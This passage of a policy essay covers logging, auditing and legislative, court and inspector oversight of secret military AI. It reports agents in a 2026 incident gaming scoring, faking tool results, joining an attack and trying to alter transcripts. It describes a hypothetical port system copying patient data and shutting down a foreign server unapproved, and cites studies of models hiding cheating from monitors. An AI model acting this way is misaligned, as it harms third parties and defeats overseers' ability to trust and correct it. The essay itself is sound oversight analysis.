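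| 02:10:50 | Blocks the intruder at the port's firewall | Protect the crane controls | Order | Not needed | Firewall's own log confirms the block |
| 02:11:40 | Copies the clinic's traffic | Trace the attacker | None found | None sought | 3 gigabytes, including patient data |
| 02:13:20 | Shuts down the foreign server with an administrator's credential | Prevent a second attempt | None found | None sought | Server offline; its other services not checked |
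| 02:14:00 | Alerts the duty officer | Report the acts above | Order | Not needed | Officer opens the alert at 02:19 |

Those cells contain the word "none" because an auditor could not tell from a blank cell whether nobody had approved the act or nobody had recorded the approval. The fourth entry also implies that somebody decided, perhaps months before the attack, to give the system a credential for a computer abroad.

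The log should not duplicate the patient data. It can identify the copied files by source and size, while the command seals the files themselves until a judge decides what to do with them.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI, led to an unusually detailed attempt by outsiders to reconstruct what AI agents had done. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access and their findings.

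OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also redact non-public information and allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning.

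The investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scoring. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's first account as a theft of test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This affects the remedy, because securing the answers would not have removed that goal.

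To check that their records were nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. An auditor can use the same method wherever two systems record the same events.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they may have missed more skilful fakes. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages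 but could not rule it out.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, and the investigators revised their report substantially. Auditors who get only one visit and one selection of files could misunderstand what happened.

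Wijk and colleagues also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and said investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. It is fair to hold governments to that standard, because an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to soften criticism, and a defence ministry has more to hide than OpenAI.

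### Who keeps the log and how tampering shows

The faked results are a reason not to rely on a log the AI system can write to. The port's firewall should keep its own record of every command it receives, on a computer the system cannot reach. Auditors can then compare this record with the system's log.

People may also alter a log after the event. Software can expose this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file:

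1. The software computes the hash of the first entry and includes it in the second.
2. It computes the hash of the second entry, which now depends on the first, and includes it in the third, and so on.
3. At short intervals it sends the latest hash to somebody outside the command.

If an officer changes or deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match, and the officer cannot repair the chain without also changing the copy held outside. But the method cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every event. It also doesn't protect entries written since the last hash was sent out. If the command sent the hash once an hour, somebody could rewrite all four minutes of the port incident before the next one went out.

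The command needs a working copy of the log. A second full copy should go to an office that the commander cannot direct, such as an inspector general. A court or legislative committee could hold only the log's hashes, which reveal almost nothing about an operation. Even a committee without secure storage could keep them and later check whether the log it received was the original. Giving more people the full log would make it harder to destroy every copy but easier to steal one, and a complete record of a ministry's AI use would be valuable to foreign spies.

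### Zero retention and classification

Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps none of the government's prompts or the model's answers. The government has good reason to require this, since a supplier that stored the data would hold military secrets. But without these records, the supplier cannot notice misuse or help reconstruct an incident.

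The rule binds only the supplier, so the ministry can record everything that passes between its own network and the model. The chain of thought may still be lost, because some suppliers give customers only a summary of it and could delete the full text. The contract should require the supplier to send the full text to the ministry's log.

Classification restricts who may read the log and which machines may process it. A March notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the federal classification system, bars staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to any environment not accredited for it. A log of a secret operation is also secret, so an AI tool for searching it needs the same accreditation. Arranging this may take time, because GAO's October review found no Responsible AI tools on the Marine Corps' classified networks.

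An operation may also draw on several secret programmes, each with its own list of people allowed to know about it, and perhaps no auditor is on every list. The ministry could keep a separate index containing only the time of each act, the type of tool used and whether anyone approved the act. If security rules allowed a lower classification for the index, more auditors could see it and at least count the acts that nobody approved.

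### Whether a log is an official record

In the United States, the Federal Records Act determines which documents an agency must preserve. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August 2026, whether a prompt, an answer or an audit trail counts as a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether officials relied on it in a decision or circulated it. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record.

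An agency's audit trail of its employees' AI use becomes a record only in some circumstances, such as when the agency captures it for an investigation. Until then, the agency may delete it without the approved schedule that deleting a record requires. The agency could therefore lawfully delete the evidence before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

A log left with the supplier is even less likely to count as a record, because the agency has not necessarily "received" material that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. Even a log that does count may not last. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, it can destroy the record after its last use, unless it needs the record for legal or financial reasons.

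There is a strong case that the log in the port case is a record. The act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions adequately, and nothing else would document the shutdown of an ally's server. The guidance adds that agencies' policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress. However, it lists only five common uses of AI: research, summarising, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents. It does not discuss AI systems that act by themselves, and it leaves each agency mainly responsible for classifying AI material. To be certain, a command should declare its logs to be records and obtain a retention schedule for them.

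The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but its public text has no rule on keeping logs. Under that definition, an agency could monitor a system live and correct it without saving any record of what the system did.

Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging and designate the logs as federal records. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June, would require some of this. Before the Pentagon deployed a high-consequence AI application, a senior official would have to confirm that the application had logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". High-consequence applications include AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's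 own systems, so the bill would cover the port system. But it does not specify what a log must contain, how long the Pentagon must keep it or who should hold it.

The EU's AI Act generally requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The act does not cover exclusively military systems.

### Stated reasons as evidence

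A model may give its reasons in its chain of thought before it acts, or when someone asks afterward. The later explanation is weaker evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

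A model's chain of thought can also leave out what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

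Reading the chain of thought is still useful for catching misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A ministry should ask its supplier whether the model was trained this way, because a clean chain of thought would then be much weaker evidence of good behavior.

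How far a log of the model's reasoning can be trusted also depends on the difficulty of the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without writing the steps down. Planning a long cyber operation is probably such a task. But deciding to copy some traffic may take no written reasoning, so the reason given in the log, "trace the attacker", could be true, incomplete or added after the decision.

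The 2026 incident supports giving a system's admissions more weight than its innocent explanations. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Such an admission is strong evidence because a model has little reason to invent one. The same agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked hard to find ways to alter them. An auditor should therefore give innocent explanations little weight, particularly when the system expects an audit.

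Auditors can test a stated reason by changing the facts, as Chen and colleagues did with their hints. Suppose the port system's stated reason for copying the clinic's traffic was to trace the attacker. Auditors could rerun the incident with the attacker's route already known to the system. If it still copies the traffic in most reruns, tracing the attacker was not the whole reason.

### How many actions people must check

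A command cannot investigate every action this closely. If one action in 10,000 breaks a rule, a randomly chosen action is clean with probability 0.9999, and *n* of them are all clean with probability 0.9999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, reviewers need

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Reviewing about 30,000 actions at five minutes each takes about 2,500 hours, and on average the reviewers will find only three violations. This number of actions assumes that they recognise every violation they see. If they recognise half, they need to review about 59,900 actions.

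An automated filter can direct auditors to suspicious actions. Suppose the system takes a million actions a day, 100 of which are violations, and the filter flags 90% of violations and 1% of everything else.

| | Actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Permitted actions | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 identifies a real violation. Reviewing every flag takes about 841 hours a day. That requires 105 people working eight hours each day, or a total staff of about 147 if each person works five days a week. But reviewers spend only about nine hours for each violation they find this way, compared with 833 hours when they choose actions at random.

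A stricter filter needs fewer reviewers but misses more violations. If it flagged only 0.1% of permitted actions and 70% of violations, 11 people could review each day's flags, but it would miss 30 violations instead of 10. The political controllers should decide how strict the filter is, because that determines how much unlawful conduct the state is willing to overlook to save money.

The command can also concentrate on the actions that could do the most harm. With the same million actions, it might divide them like this:

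| Kind of action | Number | Share reviewed | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches outsiders' data or computers | 500 | All | 42 |
| Changes something on the port's network | 20,000 | 5% | 83 |
| Only reads the port's own data | 979,500 | 0.1% | 82 |

This would take about 26 people, and they would see both the copying of the clinic's data and the shutdown of the foreign server. Software should sort the actions by the tool the system used and the computer it acted on, because a faulty or deceptive system might describe a serious act as minor. The command should still sample the actions ranked least serious. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a violation, so reviewers should also read some whole tasks from start to finish, which takes far longer than five minutes each.

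### AI reviewers that share the system's faults

With numbers like these, any ministry will want AI systems to do the first review. Suppose the first AI filter detects 90% of violations, and a second AI reviewer checks everything the filter did not flag and also detects 90%. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's, the two together miss one violation in 100. If they miss the same violations, the second reviewer adds nothing and they still miss ten in 100. Even models from different companies share many errors, so the true figure will usually lie between these two.

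Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reviewer look at the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because the other agents had approved it.

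The AI reviewers also made more ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found no lies but were not confident they would have noticed one. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

A ministry that uses an AI reviewer can reduce the risk of missed violations by choosing one whose errors overlap little with those of the system under review. Staff can test the reviewer with planted violations, as they would a human approver, and should read some of the actions it cleared as well as those it flagged. The reviewer should have no way to exchange messages with the system.

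### GAO's framework as an audit guide

Auditors also have to examine the organisation around the system. GAO published a framework for this in June 2021, with 31 practices under four principles. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, recommended it to a House subcommittee. The right-hand column below applies the framework to the port case.

| Principle | Practices | A question for the cyber command |
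|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Who had the authority to correct the system that night? |
| Data | 8 | Which data did it depend on, and how did staff protect private information? |
| Performance | 9 | Did officers follow the procedures for supervising it? |
| Monitoring | 5 | Did staff record earlier faults and what they did about them? |

For each practice, the framework lists questions to answer and evidence to collect, usually by reviewing documents and interviewing the people responsible. To audit human supervision, for example, an auditor collects the written procedures and an assessment of how the work divides between people and the system, then checks whether the system gives people accurate information they can interpret. In the port case, such an audit might have revealed that one duty officer had to supervise a system that could finish before the officer had read the alert.

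The framework also ties the frequency of monitoring to how fast conditions change. GAO says software that recognises objects in images may need less frequent checks than software that detects phishing, because attackers adapt to avoid detection. A port defence system needs more frequent checks for the same reason.

GAO's framework is guidance, and it has gaps when used to audit general-purpose AI systems. Auditors using it assess "to what extent" an agency has done something, but it sets no pass mark. A ministry that did not build its model may be unable to answer some questions, such as where the training data came from. GAO also wrote the framework before AI agents were in common use, and much of it concerns software that makes predictions. A command could have every document the framework lists and still be unable to explain why its system shut down a server.

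Auditors could also test the log by picking 20 high-stakes actions and 20 others at random, then trying to reconstruct each one from the log without the command's help. If they can establish the order, the inputs and the approval for only 28 of the 40, the log is inadequate, even if the paperwork is good.

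## Oversight by legislatures, courts and inspectors when the work is secret

A complete log does not make a command accountable if nobody outside the command may read it. Journalists and opposition parties can request records from most ministries, but military and intelligence agencies classify theirs. The job of questioning these agencies falls to a few committees, courts and inspectors with access to secrets.

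### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, describes two barriers to oversight. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is the AI system (discussed in a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*; Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). An overseer who gets past the secrecy around an ordinary operation can question the officer who made the decision. With an AI system, the overseer may find only a log and a stated reason that might not be the real one.

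*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews how the secret use of AI affects each overseer. An agency's lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a model. Legislators may not know whether AI produced an important intelligence report, or how much autonomy a weapon had when it hit the wrong people, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not want to find out, because both American parties regard AI as vital to competition with China.

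Deeks proposes that:

- Congress pass a statute that restricts high-risk uses of AI in national security and bans AI from nuclear command and control;
- agencies report on these uses much as they report covert action and risky cyber operations, with prompt notice of certain AI decisions;
- a joint committee of both chambers specialise in AI;
- an independent board of experts with access to secrets review the systems;
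- agencies explain publicly why they use AI in decisions and how they test it.

Patel supports more reporting but points out that notice rules assume separate, identifiable acts. A system that supports a command around the clock may take a million actions a day, and Congress would have to specify which ones must be reported. It could base that choice on effects, for example by requiring an agency to report whenever a system reads citizens' communications without approval or disables a computer in an allied country.

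Patel also wanted agencies to publish summaries of the AI inventories that Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, required. President Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, so Congress would have to write the inventories into law to guarantee them.

Deeks also looks for help from allies, journalists and technology companies. She told a panel in September 2025 that she had become more pessimistic about the companies, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Anthropic was later more willing to resist the Pentagon than she might have expected. But it could not see how the Pentagon used its model, so it could object only to contract terms, not to particular operations.

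### Who could see the port operation

Suppose the cyber command in the port case is American. The table lists the main oversight bodies and what each would probably miss.

| Body | Powers | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Closed hearings, subpoenas, limits on funds | The server shutdown, if the Pentagon treated it as a military operation |
| Armed services committees | The same powers over the Pentagon | The copied clinic data, if the notice covered only the shutdown |
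| Inspectors general | Reading records, interviewing staff, reporting to Congress | Either act, if the secretary blocked the inquiry |
| Surveillance court | Approving or refusing certain surveillance | Both acts, because nobody applied for permission |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reading classified records, giving advice | Both acts, unless they were part of counterterrorism |

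Congress created an intelligence committee in each chamber in the 1970s, after investigations exposed domestic spying and assassination plots. Intelligence agencies must keep these committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and planned activities. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

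Whether an operation counts as sensitive depends partly on its intended effect and on an assessment of its risks. An act that nobody planned may have neither a recorded intention nor a risk assessment. Congress could close this gap by also requiring notice based on an operation's actual effects.

Oversight is also divided between committees, so no committee would necessarily hear about all three of the port system's acts. Deeks's joint committee could look at the whole incident if the existing committees gave up some of their control over the subject.

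Committee members who do learn a secret can find it hard to use. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records before Edward Snowden disclosed it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it in public without revealing classified information.

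Legislative committees often have to read an agency's secret records on the agency's own computers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to drives that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme. If a committee used an AI tool hosted by the agency it was investigating, the agency might be able to read every question the committee asked.

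### Inspectors general

An inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head, but works inside the agency and so has the best access of any overseer. In the port case, an inspector could read the whole log, interview the duty officer and find out who gave the system a credential for a foreign server.

The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or operational plans if the secretary decides national security requires it. Congress must then receive notice. The president can also dismiss inspectors general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. An inspector who investigates a project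 the president favours now has reason to expect that even an illegal dismissal would stand.

### The surveillance court and the alert list

The chief justice selects the 11 federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court usually hears only from the government, although it has been able to appoint outside advisers since 2015. The judges therefore depend heavily on the agency to describe its own technology, an arrangement that can fail, as a 2009 case showed.

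When the court approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, it let analysts search them only for numbers with a reasonable, articulable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers and automatically compared it with new records each day. The agency told the court that every number on the list met the standard. In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing, asked how the list worked and learned that this was untrue. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list, the NSA had approved only 1,935, or about 11%, as meeting the standard.

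The NSA said its staff had understood the court's rule to cover only "archived" data, not records that the software checked before they entered the main database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The agency also argued that a match with an unapproved number did not by itself open the archive, and only prompted an analyst to consider whether the number met the standard.

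The false description also had a more ordinary cause. An NSA lawyer drafted it for a 2006 report to the court, colleagues who knew the facts did not correct it, and later reports repeated it. The agency's director told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

In March 2009 Walton concluded that the privacy rules had never worked effectively. He let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except when life was in imminent danger. The NSA reviewed the whole system and found further violations. By September the court was satisfied enough to let the agency approve numbers itself again. The public learned of the case only in 2013, when the government declassified the documents after Snowden's disclosures. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and required the government to review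 the court's important opinions for release.

At the panel on Deeks's book, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use. The alert list supports his doubt, because the court did not know how it worked even though it was simple software. But once the lawyers asked the right question, engineers could establish exactly which numbers were on the list and what the software did with them, whereas they could not explain as exactly why a language model copied the clinic's traffic.

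A judge can ask for evidence that does not depend on the agency's description. An application to use an AI system could include the system's error rates and a demonstration on test cases the court chooses. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask for error rates and details of training data. Patel doubts that it would ask unprompted and suggests that Congress require this information.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

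The board would be the natural place for Deeks's expert review. It has five seats, at most three of which may go to one party, and its members can read classified material. In 2014 it published a detailed report on the telephone programme, and a majority concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis. But its remit is counterterrorism, so Congress would have to widen it to cover most military AI.

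The board currently has one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign or face dismissal. One was about to finish her term, and the president dismissed the other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had also handled the alert list, ruled that the dismissals were illegal. He wrote that such power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the government's appeal, which depends on whether Congress restricted the president's power to remove members.

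The appeal then paused to await a Supreme Court case about other agencies, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will, which Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* calls a major win for Trump. The board's case was still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warned that the case could affect other agencies. The ruling makes it doubtful that Congress could protect members of a new AI board from dismissal, as it protected members of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

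The Record reports that the board needs three members to open new inquiries or finalise recommendations, but that its staff can still publish. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) appeared on 2 April with Williams as the only member listed. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. The staff found that the programme was valuable and that compliance had improved. They also worried that the FBI might miss threats by searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

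Critics dismissed the report as the work of one Trump appointee. The board replied that it had followed rules that a full board adopted in October 2024 for operating without a quorum. The staff may be right about Section 702, and a fall of about 90% in searches deserves an explanation. But a report that favours the government persuades few doubters when the president has just removed everyone likely to dissent.

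GAO has firmer protection because it belongs to Congress. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves for 15 years. But the president chooses the nominee, from candidates that include those a congressional commission recommends. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Nominations* lists a hearing on Eric Ueland, who has held a senior post in Trump's budget office. GAO also has less power over intelligence work, because it cannot sue for records on activities the president designates as foreign intelligence.

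### Approval before the act or review after it

Most of these American bodies review what agencies have already done. The Netherlands and Britain make greater use of approval beforehand.

A Dutch intelligence service needs a minister's permission to hack a computer or intercept communications. A three-member board, the TIB, then decides whether that permission was lawful, and the service cannot go ahead if the board finds it unlawful. At least two members must have been judges, so the third can be a technical expert. A separate body, the CTIVD, inspects how the services use their powers.

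In Britain, a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, reviews a minister's surveillance warrant before it takes effect. The commissioner considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, using the same principles as a court reviewing a government decision. In an emergency, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. The commissioners' office also inspects agencies afterward.

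Prior approval can prevent harm that later review could only document. Even after the clinic's data had been copied, an order to destroy it would give patients some protection, but nothing could undo a missed ambulance call. But the approver judges a plan, and an AI system may depart from it. The surveillance court had repeatedly approved the NSA's plan for the telephone records before anyone checked the alert list.

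Approval can also be too slow, because hackers can switch servers before a board has time to meet. Dutch services complained that they lost track of attackers while waiting for permission. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 now covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. It lets the services add a server to an existing permission when a target starts using it, without returning to the TIB. In exchange, the CTIVD can watch an operation while it runs and order it to stop. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan to move checks on technical risks away from the board.

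The Dutch arrangement suits AI systems better than prior approval alone, because the important choices may come after approval. But neither body could have acted within the port system's four minutes. A board could have approved certain kinds of action in advance, excluding any involving foreign servers, and an inspector could then have checked the log against that approval. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), requiring independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and review afterward.

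Britain's rules also have a gap, because the commissioners' prior approval covers only hacking to obtain information. A British operation that just disabled the foreign server would probably need only a minister's authorisation under an older statute, and the commissioners would review it later.

### Covert action findings

For one kind of secret operation, American law requires the president's personal approval. Covert action means activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to keep its role hidden. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, sets out this procedure:

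1. The president decides that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and records this in a written "finding". In an emergency the president can decide first, if someone records the decision at the time and a written finding follows within 48 hours.
2. The finding names every government agency that will take a significant part and states whether outsiders will take part. Contractors do not count as outsiders, so it need not mention an AI supplier.
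3. The president reports the finding to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or can delay the notice and explain why.
4. The president reports any significant change to the operation, and any significant undertaking under an existing finding, in the same way.

Congress receives notice but has no veto. It can object privately, refuse money for later stages or change the law. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or an American statute, though it can authorise a breach of foreign law.

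Apart from the 48-hour exception, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened. Congress added this rule in 1991 because of the Iran-Contra affair. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a finding, and in December President Reagan signed one that purported to approve the shipment retroactively. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the signed copy.

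### Can a finding cover an act nobody ordered?

Findings can be broad. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that a secret finding Trump signed in 2018 let the CIA conduct a wider range of cyber operations and approve many of them without going back to the White House. The statute requires a finding to name agencies and objectives, but not every target or method, and it doesn't require a person to choose each step.

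Suppose that a finding authorised an agency to "disrupt foreign cyberattacks on American ports", and that the agency's AI system shut down the server. The government's lawyers could reasonably argue that the finding covered the shutdown, just as it would cover an unplanned step by a human operative. They would have more trouble with the fourth requirement, because disabling a computer in an allied country, along with the ambulance dispatch service that used it, looks like a significant undertaking that the committees should normally have heard about beforehand. The agency could not have given them advance notice, because its system made the decision at 02:13 and carried it out immediately.

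If the finding did not cover the shutdown, the president could not authorise it retroactively the next morning. The 48-hour exception allows time to write down a decision the president has already made, and the president was not involved in this one. The agency would have to report the shutdown to the intelligence committees as an unauthorised and possibly illegal activity, and explain how it would correct the problem.

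The military command in the port case would probably not need a finding. The statute excludes "traditional" military activities from covert action, and since 2018 another law has counted clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. The command would have to notify the defence committees within 48 hours if the shutdown met the definition of a sensitive operation. So two agencies could use the same AI system to take the same action, and only one would need the president's signature.

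The definition of covert action also depends on what the government intended. If an AI system ran a hidden operation on an ally's server, the agency using it could claim that nobody intended the operation and so no covert action took place. Accepting that claim would reward the agency for leaving more decisions to the system. Congress could address this by treating anything an AI system does under an agency's authority as the agency's intended act for the purposes of notice.

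A president who wants to use AI under a finding can reduce the uncertainty by listing the countries, kinds of computer and worst side effects that the finding permits, and excluding everything else. The committees would then know what they had been told about, and an inspector could check the log against the list.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why legislators who seem to neglect oversight may be acting sensibly. They compared "police patrols", in which legislators regularly inspect an agency's work for violations, with "fire alarms", which are rules that let citizens and interest groups find violations and complain. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the work and a legislator who answers a complaint gets credit from a grateful voter, whereas a patrol mostly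 examines conduct that nobody objects to.

Alarms work when the people whom an agency wrongs know about it. Suppose an agency wrongs 100 people, half of them realise it and one in ten of those complains. Each person then has a 5% chance of complaining, and the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

If secrecy means only one person in 10,000 realises what happened, the chance of a complaint falls to about 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why a legislature can learn almost nothing from a lack of complaints about a secret programme.

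In the port case, the clinic's patients would have no way of knowing that a military system had copied their records. The ambulance service would notice that its server had failed but might blame the hacker. The allied government's investigators would have the best chance of tracing the shutdown, but they would complain to diplomats, not to a congressional committee. Requiring the agency to tell the committees about any protest from an ally over a cyber operation could improve this.

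Secret work therefore needs more routine inspections, even though legislators have little electoral reason to fund them. A committee could have its staff inspect a random sample of an AI system's high-stakes actions every quarter, using the methods auditors apply to logs. It could also require that, once an operation no longer needs protection, agencies tell people that the government collected their data. German law has long required this for some surveillance, with exceptions.

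Forethought suggests that software should automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a surveillance court or a congressional committee, so that reports do not depend on a victim complaining. But the software can produce thousands of false alarms a day, too many for a committee with a few dozen cleared staff to read. An inspector general's office could review the flags first and send the committee the confirmed violations, the total number of flags and a random sample of those it dismissed. The agency using the AI should not be able to change the software without telling the committee.

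### What protects a whistleblower

Insiders can also report violations. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The inspector has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee who wants to contact the committees directly must first tell the inspector and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

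In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that the law did not cover it. Congress received the complaint more than three weeks after the deadline, and only because the inspector general had told the committees it existed. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

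The law forbids agencies to punish people for using these channels, including by revoking their security clearances. But an intelligence employee who suffers reprisals generally has to turn to inspectors general and agency heads for a remedy instead of a court. Somebody who takes classified information to a newspaper has no such protection and may go to prison. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had raised concerns inside the government about a wasteful surveillance project before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but dropped those charges the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

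AI may leave fewer people who know enough to complain. In the port case, perhaps only the duty officer and an engineer would see the entry about the clinic. AI could also make it easier to find out who complained. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor on the panel about Deeks's book, warned that a president could use AI to check whether employees across the executive branch are following the president's priorities. A system that scans staff messages for that purpose could detect a draft letter to an inspector general.

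Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to speak to Congress. For AI systems, a law could let anyone with lawful access to a log show an entry directly to cleared committee staff. It could also forbid agencies from using AI tools to identify those who do. The committees would need secure rooms and on-call staff to receive these disclosures, because more disclosures would create more chances for secrets to leak.

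### AI as an aid to oversight

Oversight bodies cannot read millions of log entries without AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026) announces $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits for democratic oversight bodies over the following year. The company also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision.

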